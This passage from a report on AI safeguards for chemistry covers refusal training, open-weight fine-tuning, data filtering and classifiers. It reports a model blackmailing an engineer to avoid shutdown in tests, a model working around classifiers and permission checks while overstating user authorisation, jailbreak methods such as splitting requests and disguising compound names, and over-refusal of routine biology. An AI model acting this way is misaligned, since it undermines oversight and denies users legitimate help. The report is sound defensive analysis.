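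The model can also answer just the safe part of a request, while a filter can only allow or block text. For example, when a technician asks about an old bottle of reactive chemical, the model can explain the signs of degradation and when to leave the bottle alone and call the site's safety officer.

The model has no independent information with which to check a student's claim that a supervisor has approved an experiment. Training it to accept such claims would help liars, and training it to disregard them would deny honest chemists the help they need. More training cannot solve this because the conversation does not contain the information needed to verify the claim.

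The model cannot connect requests that one person spreads over several accounts. Some products carry notes over from earlier chats, but this helps only within a single account.

Training is also slow to change. Control lists change from time to time, as when the Chemical Weapons Convention's member states added the Novichok agents in 2019. To make its model treat a new family of compounds differently, a developer would have to write new examples or policy, train the model on them, and test whether its other behavior had changed. Customers with products built on the older version would then switch on their own schedules. In the meantime, an operator can add an instruction, and a developer can update a separate classifier without retraining the model, which is one reason to keep rules that change often out of the weights.

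### Whether the training carries over

A developer cannot train a model on every request that a chemist might make, so the value of this layer depends on whether what the model learns from its training examples holds in situations that differ from them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence. It examines a different kind of failure, in which an AI model working on its own in a fictional office misbehaves to reach its goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The study involved no chemistry or dangerous user requests, so its results apply to refusals only by analogy, although the training methods are largely the same.

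The problem appeared in the Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training was enough for chat, but not for when the model used tools and acted on its own. A chemistry company that connects a well-behaved chatbot to instruments and ordering systems is making the same move from chat to tool use.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the model declined to misbehave, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations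 than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

Training that looked nothing like the tests worked better than training that resembled them. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model, which has no tools, only gives advice. A small amount of this data matched the results of about 28 times as much test-like training, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

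In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary chat training helped a little.

Other work from Anthropic's research programmes suggests the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about the principles behind their safety training, then gave both the same safety training. The models ended up with different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise fixes for ten kinds of failure, including giving in to attempts to get around safeguards. They report that the best fixes also worked on a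 benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These encouraging results make it hard to argue that safety training can only teach a model to pass its tests. But Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now spends more time on such problems, partly because Claude and other systems have done things in real use that their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems. Kutasov and colleagues showed that broader training can work, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers still cannot rely on it.

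Buyers of a chemistry product should test the model in the form people will use. A model that refuses a dangerous request in plain English may not refuse when the compound appears as a string of characters in a spreadsheet, halfway through an automated task. Renaming the assistant could also change its behavior. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, and operators often rename their assistants. Buyers should also ask whether the developer trained on questions like those in its published tests, and keep some test questions that no developer has seen.

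## Open-weight models, where deployment controls can be removed

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This is useful to chemists because a company can keep its questions in-house and a research group can use the same version for years. But most of the developer's controls don't come with the downloaded weights.

If a student downloads the model behind the department's laboratory assistant and runs it at home, the student's questions never reach the classifiers on the developer's servers. Nobody checks a login, and the developer has no log to review. The developer could publish a classifier along with the weights, but the student could choose not to run it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable.

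If a company discovers that its hosted model gives dangerous help, it can patch or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall published weights that others have already downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for a different margin of safety for open models. In practice, the developer has to judge before release what the model could do for someone who has removed every safeguard that can be removed.

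### How further training weakens refusals

Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects come with the download. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Those figures are for Beam as released and may not hold for a copy that someone else has trained further.

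Further training, or fine-tuning, can undo refusals because the same process created them. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to dangerous questions and leaves its knowledge in place, so a fairly small number of examples of the opposite behaviour can bring the answers back. Researchers have designed training methods to resist this, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already published thousands of open models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A user therefore does not need to know how to fine-tune a model to get one without safeguards.

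Refusals can also weaken by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training. A coatings company that fine-tunes an open model on its own laboratory reports might get a model that answers coatings questions better but refuses fewer harmful requests. The company should repeat its safety tests after every round of training.

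### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material by removing it from the training data, which is called pretraining data filtering. One of the fullest public accounts of this method is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper covers biology, but the steps would be the same for chemistry.

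1. **Define the hazardous material.** The team started from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. These were a proxy, meaning that they covered neighbouring knowledge and not actual weapons instructions.
2. **Detect it.** A language model extracted key terms from those documents, and a simple word search looked for them in the training data. More than 90% of documents passed. A classifier could then read the rest, to rescue harmless ones that happened to contain alarming words.
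3. **Remove it.** The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training set.
4. **Train.** The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything, and gave them all the same amount of text.
5. **Test the target knowledge and neighbouring skills.** A filter that removes all of biology would pass the first test and fail the second.

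On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%. So the team dropped items that models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model never saw the answer options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

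The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back at all, though it quickly undid the main rival method.

But filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a paper's abstract, it could answer questions about the contents. This is a serious gap because many chemistry assistants search the literature. Adding the rival method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced the problem. No combination of methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

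Anthropic's study from the same month is closer to this report's subject because its filter covered chemical weapons, along with biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every training document with a small classifier and removed those above a threshold. The filtered model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by a third. At that threshold, the team found no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology or in the other skills it tested.

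This is a modest result. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment cannot show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues also combined all four kinds of weapon in one score, so the effect on chemistry is unknown. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

A classifier that does well on artificial documents may still fail on real training data. The researchers' most accurate classifier on artificial documents was a large model following written instructions. When they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

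### The protein study

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a safeguard. In October 2026 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations reported how well this safeguard works and how long it lasts.

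In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models from the widely used ESM-2 family at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full set of about 50 million sequences and others on filtered sets, which left out between 0.1% of the sequences (proteins from viruses that infect humans) and 4.8% (all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms). They then tested how well the models handled viral and non-viral proteins when filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch.

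Filtering all viral proteins out of the training data lowered the largest model's correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and barely changed it for other proteins. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions on viral proteins also grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, while the correlation for non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 in both versions.

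But most of the performance loss was on retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had learned best. For the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted mutation effects almost as well as the unfiltered one. An average score can therefore overstate how much a filter protects against a particular virus.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences it had removed, which restored almost all of their performance at every model size. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

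The team trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, which probably made the filter look weaker. They also didn't account for the effort of finding the removed data, though most viral sequences are public. The tests measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

The language-model and protein results differ mostly in how the teams describe durability, although the language-model result looks much more encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the makers of their test materials spent over $200,000 on the datasets and questions. Filtering may therefore be most durable where the removed material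 is hard to find again.

### Attempts to make filtering last

Filtering training data more precisely seems to help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to preserve. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this reduced medical learning as much as cutting training computation about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The model also became slightly worse at biology. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning as for a model that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

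Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained against the unwanted material. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which adjust the model's weights to make it predict text better, they took one step to make it predict medical documents worse. The resulting model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, from roughly one book to twenty, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

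Filtering training data removes knowledge for every user, including a defence laboratory that needs it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative developed with the research company AE Studio. The developer adds a separate group of neurons to the model for each sensitive subject, and training on text about that subject updates only that group. The developer can then delete the group from the public version and keep it for vetted users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering and was about as resistant to fine-tuning. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and none of the subjects tested was chemistry.

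### Whether filtering suits chemistry

The protein team could define its target easily because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Chemistry has no such label, and although the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list compounds, much of what a weapon maker would need to know appears in documents that never mention those compounds, such as textbooks on purification and papers on industrial safety.

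The models in the protein study also learned little about one viral family from the others, so removing a family's data removed most of their skill with that family. But chemists study reactions because what works for one compound often works for related ones. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) acknowledges that even if a model is built on data chosen for legitimate drug and materials work, its general chemical knowledge could still apply elsewhere.

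A developer could remove more training data, but Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Chemistry seems likely to include such abilities.

The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of help sought. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, it could keep a model from learning an unusual step in making a particular agent. A narrow filter would probably leave intact most of the model's ability to work out why a reaction keeps failing, because that skill draws on thousands of ordinary examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists troubleshooting laboratory errors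 among the ways AI can assist with biological and chemical weapons.

Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data can create a safety risk. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models everyday health questions, some answers were fluent but completely false. A chemistry model with a similar gap might tell a technician that two incompatible wastes can share a container. Refusal training can reduce this risk, though it would leave the technician without an answer. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the models trained with words and phrases removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model.

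For a chemistry model, filtering training data therefore makes most sense for a short list of rare, specific details that an honest chemist would hardly miss. It is more worthwhile for open models than hosted ones because few other safeguards will survive release. Some developers already do something similar for biology. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025. Companies publish few details of how they filter, however.

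### What an operator can add

Whoever runs an open-weight model can build controls around it. If a university hosts one on its own server, students who use it through the university's website cannot switch off its filters or logs, because they do not have access to the server. The controls fail only against people who run their own copy. The university still has to find a filter that works.

In August 2026 LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested six freely available classifiers. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes the test, which used 33 requests with a concealed biological threat and 40 routine research tasks, with the data files pasted into the text. LatchBio ran each classifier three times on each request and used the majority result. For four of the classifiers, it reported both how often they missed threats and how often they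 flagged routine tasks.

| Classifier | Threats caught | Routine tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Except for Llama Guard 4, these classifiers blocked routine work at least as often as they blocked threats, so blocking requests at random would have worked as well. Shieldstral scores each request and lets the operator choose the cut-off, but no cut-off could have helped because its danger scores were higher on average for routine tasks than for threats.

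The reasons for the verdicts were also poor. The classifiers most often blocked routine tasks that named a familiar disease, such as malaria or Salmonella. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to real threats. It flagged many of the threats as "Code Interpreter Abuse" instead, apparently because the requests contained scripts or data files.

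The test was hard because the threats were hidden in technical data, most of the classifiers were built for general use, and LatchBio examined only incoming requests, not answers. The classifiers might do better with openly harmful questions. But chemists' requests can also contain a worrying compound hidden in technical data, so an operator should try any classifier on its own users' requests before relying on it, and could pair it with structure-matching software. A small operator may benefit more from limiting the assistant's tools.

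### When strict controls push chemists towards open models

If hosted models refuse too much ordinary work, professionals may switch to open-weight models, where the developer has no classifiers or logs. Honest users would then lose a good tool, and the developer would lose sight of what people are doing. People with bad intentions could switch just as easily.

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), Constantinides and Quick, who work on microbial genomics, asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps break open human cells in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert in the technique, graded their reports between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how long it was set to think. The older Claude Opus 5's report got 75% and cost $2.15, while one of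 the two reports graded 85% cost five cents.

This was one harmless prompt, written by the same expert who graded the answers, so the grades cannot be used to rank the models. The refusal is still a clear false positive, and an earlier benchmark provides some wider evidence of the same problem. LatchBio found that the hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine biology questions more often than questions with a hidden threat.

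The case for hosted controls depends on hosted models being more capable than open ones. When Opus 5.5 refused, Anthropic explained in its notice that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. If an open model can answer a question equally well, a hosted model's refusal prevents almost nothing. But if only the hosted model can work out why a difficult synthesis keeps failing, an attacker who switches to an open model gets worse help, so the control is still useful. The September comparison cannot be used to measure the difference in capability, because Opus 5.5 never answered and the question was not about troubleshooting a difficult synthesis.

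The advantage of hosted controls is also temporary. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and Maiwald and colleagues now describe a gap of a few months. A hosted control therefore mainly delays access to a dangerous ability, which gives chemical suppliers and regulators some time to prepare. Because the gap closes, a developer should keep comparing its model with the best open ones, task by task, and relax restrictions that no longer withhold anything, starting with any that block questions about soap and cell membranes.

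## Classifiers that check requests and answers

A developer that hosts its own model can run a classifier on every request and answer, and users cannot switch it off. The developer has to decide which content to restrict, and then how much harmless content it is willing to block to avoid letting restricted content through.

### From written rules to a score

Building a classifier starts with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example in which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. Most professional chemistry falls between those two. For instance, a rule about storing a reference sample of saxitoxin has to be written by someone who knows why a laboratory would keep one.

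The developer then needs labelled examples of allowed and restricted content. Anthropic has a language model write them from the rules. This helps because real requests for help with a weapon are too rare to fill a training set, and because the developer can generate new examples when a rule changes. But artificial examples may not resemble what people type. They similarly misled Chen and colleagues, who were filtering training data. A developer should therefore also test the classifier on real questions from chemists.

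Training adjusts the classifier until restricted examples get high scores and allowed examples get low ones. The developer then picks a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a request or answer. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Score | Fires at a threshold of 0.5 | Fires at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework on chemical equilibrium | 0.01 | No | No |
| Storing a saxitoxin reference sample | 0.15 | No | Yes |
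| Ranking drug candidates by toxicity | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| Raising the yield of a Schedule 2 precursor | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Making a nerve agent | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 gives some protection in case the person ranking drug candidates is looking for poisons, but it also blocks the technician who tests shellfish. The developer could set the threshold between their two scores, which would block the person ranking drug candidates and allow the technician. But the scores of real requests of these two kinds will overlap, and only a better classifier can then separate them.

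Where to put the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the request through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block any request whose probability of harm exceeds one in a thousand. Nobody can reliably quantify how bad a miss would be for a chemical weapon, and a classifier's score only roughly estimates the probability of harm. This calculation still explains why a developer that fears a catastrophe will knowingly block requests that are almost certainly innocent.

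It also explains the appeal of fallback. A user whose question goes to a less capable model loses less than one who gets a refusal, so *B* is smaller and the developer can flag more questions. If *B* falls to a tenth of its value, the threshold in the example drops to about one in ten thousand. But an attacker gets an answer too, so the weaker model needs to be weak enough, or well enough protected, for that to be acceptable.

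Human review causes the user little inconvenience if the answer goes out in the meantime, but false alarms can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose 20 requests in every million are harmful and the classifier catches 19 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the reviewers get about 500 false alarms along with the 19 real cases. At 0.38%, they get about 3,800 false alarms. The figure of 20 is invented, but both percentages come from Anthropic's classifiers.

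### Reading the request, the answer and the model's activity

An input check has to predict what the answer would contain, while an output check may have to classify unfinished text if the product displays answers as the model writes them. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one input classifier and one output classifier. Together they cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

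Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders for breaking the system. They found one universal jailbreak, an attack method that works on many different questions and so could give an attacker repeated harmful answers instead of just one. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and others got the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals harmless names. An output check that reads only the disguised answer has little evidence that it is harmful. Such disguises are harder to catch in chemistry because chemists have legitimate reasons to refer to compounds by codes and abbreviations.

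Such attacks often made the model less useful. Some reduced its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied a good deal between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

For the next generation, Anthropic replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. If the request sets up a code, the classifier can use the request to interpret the answer. In tests with human attackers, this more than halved the number of successful attacks but used 50% more computation.

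Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need by adding a lightweight first stage that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second, more compute-intensive stage. Suppose the second stage adds 40% to the compute for each exchange it reads, and the first stage passes on 2% of exchanges. The average added compute is then 0.8%, plus whatever the first stage uses. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second stage clears most of them before the user notices. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first stage needs a low threshold for flagging exchanges.

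In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which works on the model's activations. At each step of processing text, a language model produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

*h* is the list of activations, *w* the learned weights, *b* a constant and σ the function that maps the total into that range. The model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic reports that attackers find it much harder to manipulate the activations than the model's final output. It also found that probes and external classifiers catch different things, so the second stage combines the two.

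The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original version. Attackers working for Anthropic spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

Those are strong results, but a chemist can't infer from either rate what to expect. The 0.05% is an average over all kinds of traffic, most of it presumably unrelated to chemistry. The one success in 198,000 attempts isn't a determined attacker's chance of success, since many of the attempts were probably variations on ideas that had already failed. An attacker who finds a working method can also reuse it until the developer notices.

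### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also work in two stages, first checking the model's activations and then examining the content more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed blocking safeguards of this kind alongside model alignment, monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computing environment).

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that month covered biology rather than chemistry, but they are a rare example of testing a model both with and without its classifiers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused every time. The classifiers had apparently been making up for a fault in the model that testing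 only the finished product would have missed. After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even with the classifiers off.

There is less evidence about how such monitors handle chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts biological and chemical capabilities under one heading, but it labels the evaluations that determine the risk level as biological. Published results for a monitor tested mainly on biology would not show how well it handles questions about chemical reactions.

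Developers also differ in whether they would rather refuse some safe requests or answer some dangerous ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic was much more willing to refuse safe requests in order to block dangerous ones.

### Claude Fable 5's broad start

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made most requests related to biology or chemistry fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

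Anthropic doubted that a narrow block was still enough because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might use its models for dangerous biological research, and because the models had become much better at practical scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The new class of models, which includes Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models despite having no explicit training for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

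Anthropic could have built a more precise classifier first, but it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for everyone who wanted the model for programming or office work. It expected very many false positives in biology and accepted them because a single case of serious misuse could be catastrophic. In terms of the formula above, it judged *M* to be enormous and used fallback to keep *B* low.

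*B* was not always small for the people who were blocked. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and one observer remarked that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

Some researchers ran into fallbacks from their first message. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relayed a complaint from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, about fallbacks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A greeting is harmless, so one possible explanation is that a programming tool sends project files and instructions with the user's message, and a disease modeller's files are full of biology. A chemistry assistant could have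 the same problem if its operator fills the instructions with compound names and hazard data.

The disruption caused by a false positive also depended on how someone reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that the same flag produced a refusal through the API unless the developer had turned on fallback. If a company builds a laboratory assistant on such a model without planning for this, its users will see an error message halfway through a job.

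The article also reports that about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8 when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran Fable 5 through its main set of ten tests.

Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. But for requests about developing advanced AI models, it initially made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the outcry that followed and the company's apology, in which it said "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then switched to visible fallbacks for those requests too. In chemistry, secretly reducing the quality of answers would itself be hazardous, because a chemist who gets a poor answer about a reaction needs to know that a weaker model wrote it or that the system held something back.

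### What changed in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on them. It then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

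Anthropic illustrated the change by sorting requests into four bands: clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to block the last two. It also blocks some of the very likely harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Without this margin, small classifier errors at the edge of the dual-use band would let some dual-use requests through, and an attacker could get past the classifier by making a dual-use request look slightly more innocent.

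At launch the margin was so wide that it covered almost all of biology. The August update narrowed it. A developer could do that just by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. That improvement would allow a narrower margin without more misses.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. In September, Anthropic gave the same figure for a narrower category, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description better fits the improvements, which let patients ask about laboratory results, students ask about cells, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5,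 and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure covers only one of the two kinds of error. To judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile, a buyer would also need to know how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the update.

Later versions kept the same general arrangement.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the safeguards restricted |
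|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Most requests related to biology or chemistry |
| August | Fable 5, new classifier | Dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Research and development in the life sciences |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Biology, with Mythos 5.2 available to approved organisations |

The safety margin will not necessarily keep shrinking as classifiers improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable there, even though its classifiers were more precise and raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. If models get much better at planning syntheses, chemists could also face a wider margin.

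### Where this left chemistry

Anthropic named chemistry in the June restrictions but said little about it publicly afterward. The August announcement was about biology and gave no separate figure for chemistry. Two of the areas that stayed restricted, toxicology and molecular design, are also central to medicinal chemistry, so someone who designs drug molecules would have gained little from the update. It is harder to say what changed for someone who develops paints or battery materials. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. A chemical company could check how its own work is affected by running a few hundred of its routine questions and counting the fallbacks.

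The case for restricting chemistry was weaker than the case for restricting biology. The evidence Anthropic presented at launch for broad restrictions came from biology, particularly the virus-shell test. For Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, Anthropic used automated tests of virology, DNA and RNA, but for chemistry it relied on ratings from a few experts. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model that was trained without the usual safeguards. Two chemists found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert. A third chemist rated it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

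Two ratings that high are a reason for caution, and a developer can't wait for a perfect chemistry benchmark before releasing a model. But with so little evidence, Anthropic could not have known precisely where to draw the boundary in chemistry. Broad initial restrictions are easiest to defend as a temporary measure, and they work only if the developer keeps narrowing them. Five months after Fable 5's launch, everyday users had most of what they wanted, while life scientists who needed the strongest model for research still had to apply for Mythos.

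### Changing the classifier without changing the model

Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier within two months of launch without changing the model's weights. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so it takes less time and money to train. It is also easier to test because its only output is a score. The main questions are how often it flags harmless content, how often it misses harmful content and how easily attackers can evade it.

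Anthropic could use the improved biology safeguards for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because the classifier runs on the developer's side. A probe is harder to reuse than a separate classifier because its weights fit one model's activations, so the developer has to retrain it for each new model.

Developers can sometimes correct a model quickly too. SecureBio delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. But that was before release, when no customer had built anything on the model, and the fault SecureBio reported was narrow.

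This speed can inconvenience a laboratory that has validated its software, because a question the usual model answered on Monday may fall back to another model on Tuesday. The operator should record which model produced each answer, so that if a result turns out to be wrong, the chemist can check whether it came from the usual model.

In longer automated tasks, the model may also try to work around a block. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A chemistry assistant might likewise respond to a block by trying a different tool or rephrasing a search, so the operator should have the software stop the task or ask a person after a classifier fires.

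### Why a classifier cannot tell who is asking

Toxicology stayed restricted in August because even a better classifier can't separate legitimate requests from harmful ones when the requests are identical. If a drug company and a poisoner ask for the same toxicity ranking, the classifier gives both requests the same score, so the developer must either block both or allow both.

The model also does not reliably judge users' explanations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

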